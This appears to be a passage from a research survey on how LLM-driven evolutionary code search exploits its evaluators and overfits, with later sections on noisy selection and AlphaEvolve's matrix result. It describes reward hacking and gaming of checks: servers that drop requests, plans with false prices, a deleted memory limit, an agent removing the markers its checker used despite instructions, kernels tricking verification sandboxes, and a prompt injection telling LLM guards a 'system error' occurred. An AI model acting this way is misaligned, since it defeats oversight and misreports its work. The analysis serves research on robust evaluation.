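The same problem arises wherever people optimise a measure. The economist Charles Goodhart described a version of it in 1975 when writing about monetary policy. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its familiar wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), a paper on a coding agent that rewrites its own code, quotes this line after describing an exploit by that agent.

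A simple decomposition explains why a good measure can fail once a search starts to maximise it. Write the score of a program x as

f(x) = g(x) + e(x),

where g(x) is how well x serves the intended objective, on the same scale, and e(x) is the evaluator's error. For complete schedules e is close to zero, so the score ranks them correctly. For the three-transaction program g is zero, since a database that ignores 99% of its work is useless, and the whole 21,277 is error.

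Before the search begins, the error e may be zero for every program anyone has tried, so people trust the score. The search then looks for the largest value of g + e among untried programs. When legitimate schedules reach about 4,400 and errors can reach 21,277, the program with the largest value is an exploit.

### Programs that leave out part of the work

PRISM's evaluator accepts a server that answers only 2% of its requests, and its scoring formula can reward dropping the rest. Ordinary programs score about 26. The success rate contributes at most 1 point, and the reciprocal of the worst memory pressure supplies about 25. A program that drops 98% of requests loses 0.98 points, but if the lighter load halves the worst memory pressure, it gains about 25.

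In 22 of 120 PRISM runs, the best-scoring program failed the check for served requests. The evaluator had recorded every candidate's success rate, so Oved and colleagues could exclude these programs without rerunning anything. Without that filter, the winner under all three frameworks would have been a server that does not respond to most of its users.

On Cloudcast, the top programs from two runs sent no data. They never ranked first in the comparison, and removing them changed the result by less than 0.1%.

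*Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which extends their earlier study of systems research, reports that some programs cut the apparent transfer cost by 90% by leaving out part of the data. The model was supposed to improve only the function that chooses a route, but it had permission to rewrite the whole file.

Another of their tasks involved mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks called experts and use only a few of them for each token. The program had to spread copies of the experts over several processors so that each processor did a similar amount of work. One solution balanced the work well by giving 97% of the experts zero weight. The researchers fixed the evaluator by requiring at least one copy of every expert.

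In another task, improving a team of cooperating language-model agents, some candidates bypassed one stage of the evaluation pipeline and scored well without doing the full job. Cheng and colleagues give no specific fix for this case. They generally advise combining several measures, such as correctness, efficiency and robustness, and including tests designed to detect cheating.

### Programs that supply their own evidence

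An evaluator can check that all the work gets done and still rely on information that the candidate controls. Cloudcast's simulator calculates the bill from the network data in the submitted plan, not from the network it originally gave the program. If a link costs 9 cents per gigabyte, a plan can deliver all the data but list the link at 1 cent, and the simulator will charge 1 cent.

Rerunning the program, the audit method that worked for transaction scheduling, doesn't catch this exploit because it gives the same false price. Oved and colleagues caught it by comparing each submitted network with the original. In two of the 113 runs they could check, the best program misreported its price. One was EvoX's overall winner, and removing it reduced EvoX's ratio to independent sampling from 1.08 to 1.05.

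In a PRISM run with OpenEvolve, Cheng and colleagues found a program that had removed the constraint itself. The model deleted the variable that held the processor's memory limit. Any later attempt to use the limit then caused an error, and the program caught the error and carried on. The effect was roughly this:

```python
try:
    check(memory_used <= MEMORY_LIMIT)   # this variable no longer exists
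except NameError:
    pass                                 # ignore the error and continue
```

Cheng and colleagues say that exploits were considerably more frequent and subtler when the model could rewrite the whole file, but they give no counts. They recommend starting with diff edits, which can keep the memory limit outside the part of the program that the model can edit.

The Darwin Gödel Machine removed the markers that its checker used to detect made-up tool calls. The researchers wanted to stop Claude 3.5 Sonnet from writing out imaginary tool calls, such as a report that all tests had passed when it hadn't run any. Their software inserted special markers whenever the agent used a tool, and the checker flagged a tool call as fake if the markers also appeared in the model's own text.

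The score ran from 0 to 2, averaged over three programming tasks. In a run of 150 iterations, one agent reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications because it had stopped logging the markers that the checker looked for, despite an instruction not to change them. The agent still made imaginary tool calls, but the checker no longer detected them. Another agent reached 1.67 without evading the checker, partly by deleting imaginary tool calls from its output.

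The researchers had hidden the checking functions from the agent because exploits were more frequent when it could see them. This reduced exploits but did not eliminate them. The researchers identified the perfect score as an exploit by examining the code change, and the paper does not describe a repaired evaluator. One repair could be to record tool calls outside the code that the agent can edit.

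### A cache policy that deleted nothing

A language model stores intermediate results for every token of its prompt in a KV cache, which can take up more memory than the model itself when the prompt is long. An eviction policy determines which results to discard. In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) used OpenEvolve to write such policies for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A Qwen3.5 model with 35 billion parameters proposed the edits.

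In four runs of 500 iterations, two of the winning policies scored 95.6 on a test of long prompts. The policies were supposed to discard 88% of the cache, yet the model with its full cache scored only 95.7. That was suspiciously close, so the researchers inspected the tokens and found that both policies kept everything. The cause was a few missing characters:

```python
return np.argpartition(scores, -k)[-k:]   # parent: keeps the best k tokens
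return np.argpartition(scores, -k)        # child: keeps every token
```

`argpartition` reorders all the token positions so that the best k come last, and `[-k:]` selects those k. Without `[-k:]`, the program returns every position. The evaluator measured how well the model answered questions but did not count how many tokens the policy kept.

Poudel and colleagues restored the missing characters and reran the policies. The scores fell to 68.2 and 27.0, both below the best existing method's 70.6. They also changed the evaluator to count the retained tokens and mark a policy that exceeds its budget as invalid instead of giving it a low score.

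The same exploit appeared in a longer run, in a function that the starting program had marked as off limits. At iteration 1073, the best policy scored 90.7 without the exploit. By iteration 1264, a policy that kept every token and scored 95.6 had replaced it. OpenEvolve's default prompt didn't mention the protected region, and the software didn't reject edits outside the permitted part. The researchers reported the policy from iteration 1073 instead.

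This qualifies the advice to use diff edits. They protect the rest of the program only if the framework, like ShinkaEvolve, rejects changes outside the permitted region instead of just marking that region with a comment.

### Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025, Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which combined language models with evolutionary search to write kernels, the small programs that run on graphics processors. The company claimed speedups of 10 to 100 times over standard PyTorch code. The newsletter Import AI (2025) reported that an outside user examined some of the kernels and found that the results were wrong. The system had found a memory exploit that let some kernels avoid the correctness check.

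*Kevin* (2025), a paper on training a model to write kernels, describes a bug of this type in KernelBench, a standard benchmark for the task. The evaluator first ran a trusted program, which left the correct answer in memory. It then ran the candidate kernel, which received the same block of memory for its output. A kernel that computed only part of the answer would still pass, because the rest of the correct answer was already there. Skipping work makes a kernel faster, so the bug rewarded programs that the check should have rejected. *Kevin* doesn't link the bug to Sakana's kernels, but the two descriptions are consistent.

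Sakana apologised for the oversight and made its evaluation code more robust. In a statement that appears in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, it said that evolutionary search can "find ways to trick the verification sandbox". *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) followed up with robust-kbench, a benchmark that tests kernels under more varied conditions.

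*Kernel Contracts* (2026), a paper on specifying what a correct kernel must do, reports that the follow-up also measured how much these exploits inflated the results. Some kernels had false speedups of 50 to 120 times because they skipped redundant operations, stored the outputs for particular inputs, or relied on assumptions about the model's weights. Excluding the contaminated tasks reduced the average speedup across 200 KernelBench tasks from 3.13 times to 1.49 times. This removed about three quarters of the apparent gain over the original code, although some excluded tasks may also have had real improvements.

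Programs can also exploit how the evaluator measures speed. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a benchmark of kernels written by coding agents, describes programs that replaced the timing function with one that reported a shorter time. Others moved work to a queue that the timer didn't measure, or saved the correct answer during the correctness check and returned it during the timed test. The most common exploit was to calculate with less precise numbers and convert the result back. To reject such submissions, the benchmark uses automatic checks while the program runs and a language model that reads the code. For KernelBench, *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) lists 15 exploit strategies from public reports, three of which use statistical patterns in the test inputs.

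### Approximate checks and unreliable judges

Evaluators for mathematical problems can be exploited too. In experiments by Georgiev and colleagues, AlphaEvolve exploited evaluators that only approximated conditions that must hold everywhere. For example, suppose a function must stay positive for every x between 0 and 1, but the evaluator tests only 1,000 values. The search can find a function that is positive at all of those values but negative between some of them.

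One way to make an evaluator stricter is to have it count only what it can prove. The researchers did this for a three-dimensional version of the moving sofa problem, which asks for the largest shape that can pass through a corridor with two turns. They divided the shape into many small cells, moved it in very small steps, and counted only the cells that certainly stayed inside the corridor throughout. This proved that AlphaEvolve's shape has a volume of at least 1.81, while their best estimate was 1.84. The stricter score slightly undervalues good shapes, but it can't reward impossible ones.

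Other programs exploited language models inside the evaluator. In one game, AlphaEvolve's program had to identify a hidden function. For a penalty, it could question an "oracle", a cheap language model that had been given the function and told not to reveal it. The search found phrasings that made the oracle reveal the function anyway. For example, when asked whether the function was periodic, the oracle might begin its reply with "Deciding whether the function 1/(x+6) is periodic". The best programs then differed in how quickly they got the oracle to do this.

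Georgiev and colleagues restricted the oracle to "yes" and "no", and treated any other reply as "yes". This closed the leak, but the cheap model often answered difficult questions incorrectly, so the program still received unreliable information. Removing an exploit can therefore expose other weaknesses in an evaluator that the exploit had hidden.

### Does an exploit require intent?

Evolutionary searches found exploits long before they used language models. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune, Misevic and colleagues, 2020) collects examples from searches that used random mutations. In one, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures to move quickly. Some grew tall and rigid and fell over, which briefly gave them a high speed. In another, a software repair system had to fix a sorting program, and the test only checked that the output was in order. The program it produced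 passed by returning an empty list, which counts as sorted.

In a third example, Charles Ofria tested digital organisms in a separate environment and removed any that reproduced too quickly. The population evolved organisms that stopped reproducing when they received the test environment's inputs. Random variation had produced some organisms that paused there, and Ofria's filter kept them. This looks even more like deception than the earlier examples, but the organisms had no knowledge of the experiment and no concept of a test.

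Selection alone can therefore explain exploits, including some that involve language models. Deleting `[-k:]` is an easy mistake for a model to make, and the evaluator scored the result as the best policy in the run. The edit that removed the Darwin Gödel Machine's markers looks like a routine reorganisation of the logs, and its code comment reads "Use structured format instead of text markers". But the agent had been told to leave the markers alone, so carelessness isn't the only possible explanation.

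A language model has abilities that random mutation lacks. It can make several coordinated changes in one edit. The PRISM exploit, for example, deletes the memory limit and catches the resulting error. Deleting the limit alone would normally crash the program, and catching the error would have no benefit while the limit still existed, so random mutation is very unlikely to produce the exploit. A model can also use many tricks from its training data, such as replacing a timing function. If the prompt contains the evaluator's code or error messages, the model can use them to find what the checks miss.

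The clearest example is a logic puzzle that Georgiev and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve. Three guards stand in front of three doors with prizes of $0, $100 and $110. One guard always tells the truth, one always lies, and one tells the truth only about a particular door. The program may ask two yes-or-no questions before it chooses a door. The evaluator tried all 36 arrangements, with cheap language models playing the guards, and scored the program by its average prize.

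AlphaEvolve soon found questions that would guarantee $110 if the guards followed their rules. They earned only $83 on average because the cheap models playing the guards couldn't follow the logic. Simpler wording raised the average to $94. The system then proposed prompt injection, text designed to override a model's instructions, and wrote that "we attack the framework of the simulation itself". Its message told the guards that a system error had occurred and that they must answer truthfully. A more forceful version earned the full $110.

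Here the language model described the exploit before using it, which no random mutation can do. This is good evidence that the model represented the difference between solving the puzzle and manipulating the guards. It is weaker evidence of a wish to cheat, because the task was to raise the score and a correct solution had just scored poorly. The researchers report no correction. With more capable guards, the correct solution would have earned its full score, and there would have been much less pressure to find another solution.

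Models can also find loopholes without selection. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, took 32 real regulations, removed the amendments that had closed known loopholes, and asked Qwen3-30B-A3B for strategies that would score well under the original rules. The prompt included the scoring criteria but didn't ask for loopholes. Evolutionary search over the strategies rediscovered 53.4% of the loopholes, sampling many separate answers rediscovered 53.8%, and reinforcement learning, which changed the model's weights, rediscovered 61.3%.

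The strategies were written plans, not programs, and the model may have remembered some of these loopholes from its training data. But the result suggests that a large share of the exploits can come from the model, and that selection mainly determines which of them survive. The best test for coding agents would be to run the same search with the evaluator's code shown and hidden, and count the exploits in each. The Darwin Gödel Machine paper reports more exploits when the code was visible, but doesn't give the counts.

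### How rare exploits were

Oved and colleagues give the fullest count for evolutionary search. They checked the best program from nearly all of their 600 runs with gpt-5-mini:

| Task | What the evaluator wrongly accepts | Runs whose best program did this |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction scheduling | A schedule with missing transactions | 3 of 120 |
| Cloudcast | A plan that sends no data | 2 of 113 |
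| Cloudcast | A plan with false prices | 2 of 113 |
| PRISM | A server that answers 2% of requests | 22 of 120 |
| Circle packing | Nothing found | 0 of 120 |
| Heilbronn triangle | Nothing found | 0 of 120 |

At most 29 of the 593 runs, about 5%, ended with an exploit, and 22 of those were on PRISM. On transaction scheduling and Cloudcast, the rate for each exploit was about 2%, but two of the three exploits changed the headline comparison. The number of exploits therefore doesn't reliably indicate how much they distort the results.

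The rate also depends on the model. When Oved and colleagues repeated the three systems tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, all 118 transaction-scheduling winners they checked were complete. Three Cloudcast winners gave false prices.

Exploits were more common in some other settings. *SOL-ExecBench* rejected 589 kernel submissions (14.5%), though its agents weren't doing evolutionary search specifically. Two of the four 500-iteration cache runs ended with an exploit, but four runs are too few to estimate a rate.

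Evolved programs found no exploits in 240 runs on circle packing and the Heilbronn problem because the evaluators check the finished answer completely. The circle-packing evaluator tests every inequality, and the Heilbronn evaluator rejects any answer with a point outside the triangle. AlphaEvolve did exploit mathematical evaluators that tested only a sample of points, so being mathematical does not by itself protect an evaluator.

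The count covers only the failures that Oved and colleagues knew to look for. They tested whether schedules were complete, whether data arrived and whether prices were correct. A program that broke another unstated requirement would have passed both the original evaluator and their audit. The figures also cover only the program that won each run, so they leave out exploits in programs that lost to a better-scoring candidate.

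## Do the gains carry over to cases the search never scored?

A program overfits when it follows every rule of its evaluator but does worse in use than its score suggests, because the search chose it for its results on particular cases. For example, a scheduler might run every transaction but run them quickly only on the three workloads in the evaluator. Dropping transactions, by contrast, is an exploit on any workload, and a stricter check on the same three workloads would catch it. Detecting overfitting requires testing on new workloads.

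Few studies have tested evolved programs on new cases, and the results are mixed. On programming contests, about as many runs got worse on the private cases as got better, though most of the drops were tiny. On a mathematics exam, a simple majority vote beat every agent that the searches first selected. An evolved policy for renting cheap cloud machines probably kept at least part of its advantage.

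### Results that need no held-out test

A valid circle packing stays valid no matter how the search found it. Even if the search tried 10,000 programs and found the best one by luck, the radii still add up to 2.636.

A scheduler has to work on workloads that don't exist yet. Let f(x, w) be the score of program x on workload w. The people who wrote the evaluator care about the average over all the workloads the program will meet,

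G(x) = E[ f(x, w) ],

but the evaluator can only calculate the average over its own m workloads,

S(x) = (1/m) Σ f(x, wⱼ).

The search maximises S, and a held-out test estimates G. Packing 26 circles is a single case that the evaluator scores exactly, so S and G are the same.

Only a claim about the program, such as that it also packs 27 circles well, would need a further test.

### The optimiser's curse

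Even if no program has adapted to the evaluator's cases, the winner's score will usually be too high when scores are noisy. Suppose n candidates are equally good, and random error with standard deviation σ affects each score. The candidate at the top is simply the one with the luckiest error. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the top score exceeds the true value by roughly

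σ √(2 ln n)

for large n. Statisticians call this the optimiser's curse or the winner's curse.

Take 100 agent scaffolds, which are programs that make a series of language-model calls to answer a question. Each has a true accuracy of 50%, and the evaluator scores each one on 90 independent trials. The standard deviation of a score is

σ = √(0.5 × 0.5 / 90) ≈ 5.3 percentage points.

The formula gives an excess of 16 points, but 100 candidates are too few for it to be accurate. The largest of 100 normal errors averages about 2.5σ, so the best scaffold's score is about 13 points too high. It scores 63% but would score about 50% on a fresh test. Hu and Tang (2026) also warn in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* that the formula overestimates the excess when n is small. For four candidates, it gives 1.67σ, while the correct figure is 1.03σ.

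The curse grows slowly with the number of candidates. Going from 100 candidates to 10,000 raises the excess by only 41%, according to the formula. More trials per candidate reduce the excess, but a tenfold reduction takes a hundred times as many trials.

Real candidates differ in quality, which makes the winner's lead partly genuine. If true quality has a standard deviation of s and the noise has a standard deviation of e, the model that Hu and Tang use gives an average overstatement of

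κ × e² / √(s² + e²),

where κ is the expected maximum of n standard normal values (2.5 for n = 100). If s and e are both 5.3 points, the best of 100 scaffolds appears about 19 points above average. Half of that lead is real.

### Small test sets in self-improvement loops

An evolutionary search makes many such choices in a row, and noise can lead it to accept harmful changes. Suppose an edit lowers true accuracy by 5 points, and the noise in the measured difference has a standard deviation of 5 points. The edit will look like an improvement 16% of the time. In those cases, it appears to raise accuracy by 2.6 points on average, although it still lowers true accuracy by 5.

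Hu and Tang measured the effect with Qwen models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions. In each round, the model saw the current instruction and four of its failures, then wrote four new versions. The loop kept the best version if it beat the current one on a small selection set, which it reused throughout the run. The researchers kept 600 other questions out of selection.

After the first rewrite, only 4% to 39% of the new versions were real improvements, depending on the setting. In the preregistered main study, the final instruction scored 13 to 20 points higher on a 16-item selection set than on the held-out questions. With a 256-item selection set, the difference was 1 to 5 points.

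A larger selection set made the reported score more accurate, but it didn't always lead to a better instruction. Larger selection sets led to larger held-out gains on TREC, a question-classification task, but not on GSM8K, which consists of school arithmetic problems. Stricter rules for accepting a change did no better over whole runs than keeping whatever scored highest.

One possible reason is what Hu and Tang call lock-in. An instruction selected by luck has an inflated score, and a later version must beat that score to replace it. This blocks some harmful changes, but it can also block useful ones. Drawing new selection items in every round avoids lock-in, but it didn't raise the final gain in the one setting where they tried it.

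These loops changed written instructions rather than programs, and most of the models were small. But GEPA, one of the frameworks in EvoTrace, had the same problem when it optimised instructions. With 16 validation items, its scores overstated the gain by up to 26 points. The researchers recommend scoring the first and last versions on items the search never used. With 64 such items, the estimates are right on average, but a single estimate is still off by about 6 points.

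### Evolved agents for a mathematics exam

Gideoni and colleagues studied this problem by evolving programs to answer questions from AIME, a US mathematics competition with 30 questions a year. Each program was a scaffold that could call GPT-4.1-nano up to ten times per question. The search scored scaffolds on the 2024 questions, and the 2025 questions served as the held-out test.

The researchers compared three ways of finding a scaffold. ShinkaEvolve evaluated about 60 scaffolds. ADAS, an earlier system for designing agents, ran for 30 generations with GPT-4o writing the scaffolds. Independent sampling evaluated 50 scaffolds written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers also tested a method that needs no search, in which GPT-4.1-nano answers the question five or ten times and the most common answer is used as the final answer.

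Each scaffold answered the 30 questions three times, giving 90 answers. Accuracy fell by more than 10% between the 2024 and 2025 questions for all three search methods, but by only about 5% for the majority votes. The 2025 questions may be harder, and GPT-4.1-nano may have seen the 2024 questions in training. Either would also affect the majority votes, so the extra fall probably comes from the way the searches chose their scaffolds. On the 2025 questions, every scaffold from the searches did worse than majority voting.

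Running the chosen scaffolds ten times instead of three lowered their accuracy on the 2024 questions too. The questions were the same, so this part of the fall came from luck in the three-run scores. The ranking also changed. Independent sampling appeared to be the best search method after three runs, but after ten, a run of ShinkaEvolve's scaffold had a 49% chance of beating a run of the scaffold from independent sampling.

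The researchers' own noise estimate suggests that luck could explain much of the extra fall. They calculate that a standard deviation of 0.5 points would take more than 60 runs per question. Three runs would then give at least

0.5 × √(60 / 3) ≈ 2.2 points,

and the best of 50 equally good scaffolds would appear about 5 points too good. This is less than the 13 points in the worked example, partly because all the scaffolds answer the same 30 questions, and a question that the model always gets right adds no noise. The estimate is rough because it comes from a single voting scaffold on the 2025 questions.

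### Staged evaluation

Running every scaffold dozens of times would be expensive, since one evaluation typically costs $1 to $10. Gideoni and colleagues instead recommend an evaluation cascade: score every candidate cheaply, then run only the most promising ones again with more repetitions. They estimate that retesting the top 20% costs about half as much as testing every candidate thoroughly. For example, three runs for every scaffold and ten more for the top fifth average

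3 + 0.2 × 10 = 5 runs per scaffold, instead of 10.

They also changed how the winner is chosen, because an erratic scaffold can win on average score. Suppose one scaffold always scores 20%, while another scores 12% nine times out of ten and 100% the other time. The second has the higher average, 20.8%, but loses to the first in 90% of comparisons. They instead used the probability of dominance, which is the chance that one run of a scaffold beats one run of each of the others.

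With both changes, independent sampling found a scaffold that outperformed all the earlier ones on the 2025 questions, but it only did about as well as a simple majority vote over ten answers. We also can't tell from this experiment how much of the improvement came from the retesting and how much from the new selection rule.

A cascade reduces the optimiser's curse without removing it. If the top 20 of the 100 equal scaffolds each get 300 new trials, and only the new scores count, the winner's score is still about 5 points too high. Getting an unbiased estimate requires testing the winner alone once more. For final results, Gideoni and colleagues recommend at least 300 question evaluations and a 95% confidence interval.

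### Private tests in programming contests

Repeating an evaluation removes random noise, but checking whether a program suits only the evaluator's cases requires other cases, such as AtCoder's private ones. Pelleriti and colleagues used these to rescore the programs that had set new public records in EvoTrace's contest runs. The table shows how the performance rating on the private cases changed between the starting program and the final one. It leaves out five combinations of contest and framework that had no usable comparison. The table doesn't identify the model behind each run, but deepseek-reasoner wrote most of the programs in EvoTrace.

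| Framework | Rating points gained (contest) | Rating points lost (contest) | Contests with no change |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoX | None | 45 (ahc027), 3 (ahc011), 1 (ahc016) | 7 |
| GEPA | 5 (ahc016) | 489 (ahc027) | 6 |
| OpenEvolve | 1,735 (ahc026), 1,606 (ahc024), 37 (ahc008), 2 (ahc016) | 1,995 (ahc046), 69 (ahc027), 16 (ahc025) | 2 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 2,194 (ahc015), 38 (ahc008), 30 (ahc027), 10 (ahc026), 7 (ahc016) | 1,610 (ahc024), 32 (ahc039) | 1 |

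On ahc024, OpenEvolve's program gained 1,606 rating points on the private cases and ShinkaEvolve's lost 1,610, although both had improved on the public cases. Most of AtCoder's colour ranks are 400 points wide, so each change spans about four ranks. Pelleriti and colleagues don't explain the loss. A fall that large could mean that the program crashed or ran out of time on some private cases, rather than that its constants fit the public cases too closely.

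Most of the other losses are small. A separate summary by framework covers 30 runs. The private result improved along with the public one in nine runs, got worse in nine, and didn't change in twelve. The researchers count all nine losses as overfitting, but only three exceed 200 points, their threshold for severe overfitting. The other six range from 1 to 69 points, and a one-point loss is weak evidence of overfitting.

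The summary doesn't match the table above, which has 35 results, with 10 gains, 9 losses and 16 unchanged. According to the text, two of the four frameworks overfitted on at least 30% of their problems. The table supports this, with three losses in ten for EvoX and three in nine for OpenEvolve. Three frameworks would reach 30% under the summary's counts, which give EvoX eight runs and ShinkaEvolve six, with two of ShinkaEvolve's overfitting. EvoX's losses in the table are 1, 3 and 45 points, and it reaches 30% only if all three count.

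Pelleriti and colleagues also conclude that the problem predicts overfitting better than the framework does. This conclusion rests mainly on ahc027, where three frameworks lost points. The other six losses were each on a different problem.

The unchanged results are hard to interpret because a contest rating depends on how a program places against human entrants, so a small improvement may not change it. But EvoX had higher public scores and no private gain on any of its ten problems, so its public progress was a poor guide to its private results.

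This also affects the contest comparison by Gideoni and colleagues, which favoured the simple methods over ShinkaEvolve but used only the public cases. They note that repeated evaluations give nearly the same score, which makes luck a less likely explanation, but the programs could still be overfitted to the public cases. Xu and colleagues scored their final programs on hidden cases, so their comparison is better evidence of which method writes programs that also do well on cases the search never scored.

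### Cloud scheduling on new traces

In *Let the Barbarians In*, Cheng and colleagues used GEPA with Gemini 3.0 on Can't Be Late, the task of scheduling jobs on cheap, interruptible machines. The search used 30% of the recorded availability traces, and they reported results for the full set. The evolved policy saved 6% more on average than the best published policy, and up to 35% more on individual traces.

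The full set includes the traces that the search used, so this isn't a clean held-out test. But if the policy had gained nothing on the other 70%, it would have needed an average gain of about 20% on the searched traces to reach 6% overall. That is possible, but it would be a very large difference between two random samples of the same data. The policy's design also gives some reason to expect the gain to carry over. It measures how long cheap machines have recently stayed available and adjusts its thresholds accordingly, whereas the published policy follows a fixed formula.

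The same paper warns against searching on too narrow a set of cases. The main text says that using a single availability pattern hurt performance on unseen workloads, and refers to an experiment in the appendix. But that experiment found little difference between searching on 3% of the training traces and searching on all of them. With 70% of the data reserved for testing, the two searches produced similar cost curves and the same ranking of the three policies. The advice to use varied cases is sensible, but this experiment doesn't support it.

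Another experiment varied how much detail the model received about its results. Cost fell by 7.7% when the model saw only the average, by 13.0% with the five worst scenarios, and by 10.2% with every trace in detail. Cheng and colleagues attribute the smaller reduction with full traces to overfitting, but the longer prompt could also have distracted the model. To tell which explanation is right, they would need to compare scores on the searched and held-out scenarios at each level of detail.

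Noise can also make GEPA reject a good program, because GEPA first tests each proposal on a small sample. In a network simulation where data flows start at slightly random times, it rejected 89% to 97% of proposals. The researchers recommend using the median of several evaluations.

### Rules that depend on the kind of case

A held-out test usually draws its cases from the same source as those the search scored, so a program can pass it and still fail on other kinds of cases.

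FunSearch's bin-packing rule relies on every item being at least 20 units. If items could be as small as 10 units, a space of 15 units would be useful, but the rule would still avoid leaving one. Testing the rule on thousands of new items between 20 and 100 units would never reveal this problem.

Researchers who evolve such rules describe the problem as common. *EoH-S* (2025) cites work showing that a single rule with the best average score usually generalises poorly beyond the distribution it evolved on. *DHEvo* (2025), which evolves rules for integer-programming solvers, says that rules evolved on a few training instances can fail on other instances of the same problem class. Both papers use these failures to motivate their own methods, and neither gives a failure rate for evolutionary coding agents in general.

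Ke, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Co-Evolution for LLM-Based Heuristic Discovery*, evolve the test cases along with the programs. One side writes solvers, and the other writes generators that produce instances on which those solvers do badly. Each side keeps its earlier programs, so a new solver has to handle instances from a mixture of generators, not only the latest one. On several optimisation problems, the resulting solvers did better on unfamiliar instances than solvers evolved by the same kind of search on fixed instances. This suggests that fixed instances are part of the reason gains fail to carry over. The approach works best if the generators produce instances that resemble those in real use, since a solver could otherwise become good at cases that never arise in practice.

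### Validation sets that the search reuses

Machine-learning agents often set aside some data for validation, but this protects against overfitting less than it seems to. If an agent checks every new model on the same validation set, that set becomes part of the search.

*AIRA_2* (2026), a paper on research agents, cites an experiment by Toledo and colleagues on MLE-bench, a collection of Kaggle competitions. Choosing each agent's final submission by its test score instead of its validation score raised the share of competitions in which agents won a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points. *AIRA_2* attributes the gap to reuse of the validation set and to agents that manipulate the results they report. But picking the highest test score also favors submissions that got lucky on the test set, so some of the gap would appear even without either problem.

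In *Improving VLMs on Scientific Chart Analysis via Autonomous Evolution*, Dubey, Rana and colleagues (2026) evolved the code around three small vision-language models that answer questions about charts. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the edits. Average accuracy over 12 combinations of model and benchmark rose from 16.6% to 41.3%.

The researchers separated training questions from holdout questions, but used the holdout to choose which program to save. For one combination, the holdout had only 26 questions of the type that counted. A printed log shows one program scoring 57.7% on the holdout and another scoring 61.5%, a difference of one correct answer. The final accuracies cover all questions of this type, including the training questions. The paper also reports 0.5% for the starting program in one table and 38.3% for the same program on a smaller set of questions in another, without explaining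 the difference.

Still, overfitting is unlikely to account for most of the average gain of nearly 25 points. The starting programs often returned whole sentences where the benchmark accepted only a number or name. Code that shortens the answer and removes a percent sign should help just as much on new questions. The size of the improvement remains uncertain until someone tests the final programs on questions that neither the search nor the selection used.

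*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) asks why agents that reuse a validation set don't overfit more. In principle, an agent that tries many models could adapt to every peculiarity of the set. The title points to compression as the explanation, and a standard result from learning theory shows why it could work. Suppose a program can be written in b bits, using a code that someone fixed before seeing the validation cases. With m independent cases and 95% confidence, its measured accuracy exceeds its true accuracy by at most

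√( (b ln 2 + 3) / (2m) ).

For a 100-bit program and 10,000 cases, the limit is 6 percentage points, however many programs the agent tried. For 90 cases, it is 63 points, which guarantees almost nothing. A short program has little room to store the details of particular cases, so keeping programs short protects against overfitting when there are many cases. This fits the advice from Cheng and colleagues to penalise long programs and keep a separate validation set.

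## Which gains have held up outside the search?

AlphaEvolve's mathematical results have the strongest confirmation, because anyone can check a sphere arrangement or a multiplication method exactly. Google reports that evolved programs save resources in its production systems, but outsiders can't inspect the measurements. Tests by people other than the developers are rarer. In mathematics, such tests have produced better results than some of AlphaEvolve's records, but not others.

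### A 4 × 4 matrix product with 48 multiplications

The usual way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices takes 64 multiplications of individual numbers. In 1969, Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8. Using his method twice multiplies 4 × 4 matrices with 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. In its 2025 white paper, Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had found a method that needs 48 for matrices of complex numbers.

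The method has the form

AB = L₁(A) R₁(B) P₁ + … + L₄₈(A) R₄₈(B) P₄₈,

where each Lₛ(A) is a weighted sum of the entries of A, each Rₛ(B) is a weighted sum of the entries of B, and each Pₛ is a fixed matrix. To check it, a computer expands the right-hand side and compares 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 coefficients. Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* credits AlphaEvolve with the first such method over the complex numbers and lists a method with 47 as an unsolved problem.

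AlphaEvolve found the 48 products indirectly, by evolving a program that searches for such methods numerically. It started from a standard gradient-based optimiser. In Google DeepMind's published example, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Pro made 15 successive edits, adding random noise, a penalty for weights far from whole or half numbers, and several other components. The final program also tuned 13 settings, up from two in the original, so the improvement combined new structure with more tuning.

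According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), AlphaEvolve matched the best known matrix multiplication method on 38 of 54 sizes and improved on it for 14, leaving two where it fell short. For example, it reduced the number of multiplications for a 3 × 4 matrix times a 4 × 7 matrix from 66 to 63.

### Was the matrix record new?

Methods with fewer than 48 multiplications already existed. johnpmay, in *About That 4x4 Matrix Multiplication Result*, a post for users of the algebra software Maple, gives a program with 46 and worksheets for older methods by Waksman and Rosowski. Methods of this type rely on a trick like

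(a₁ + b₂)(a₂ + b₁) = a₁a₂ + a₁b₁ + b₂a₂ + b₂b₁.

One multiplication produces both a₁b₁ and b₂a₂. The matrix product includes a₂b₂, which equals b₂a₂ for ordinary numbers. The other two terms each involve only one of the matrices, so the method can calculate them once and reuse them.

The trick fails for large matrices. To multiply those, a program divides each matrix into a 4 × 4 grid of blocks, applies the method to the blocks, and repeats this inside each block. The blocks are themselves matrices, for which b₂a₂ and a₂b₂ generally differ. AlphaEvolve's method still works in this case, so its record is new among methods that can be applied repeatedly, which are the ones that matter for large matrices. Google DeepMind acknowledges the older methods in a footnote.

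*Some comments on AlphaEvolve* (Davis, 2025) questioned the practical value of the 48-multiplication method. Multiplying two complex numbers takes three real multiplications, so the method could need between 50 and 144 real multiplications for matrices of real numbers. Other researchers have since removed this difficulty with a variant, listed in a University of Lille catalogue, that still uses 48 multiplications but has no complex coefficients.

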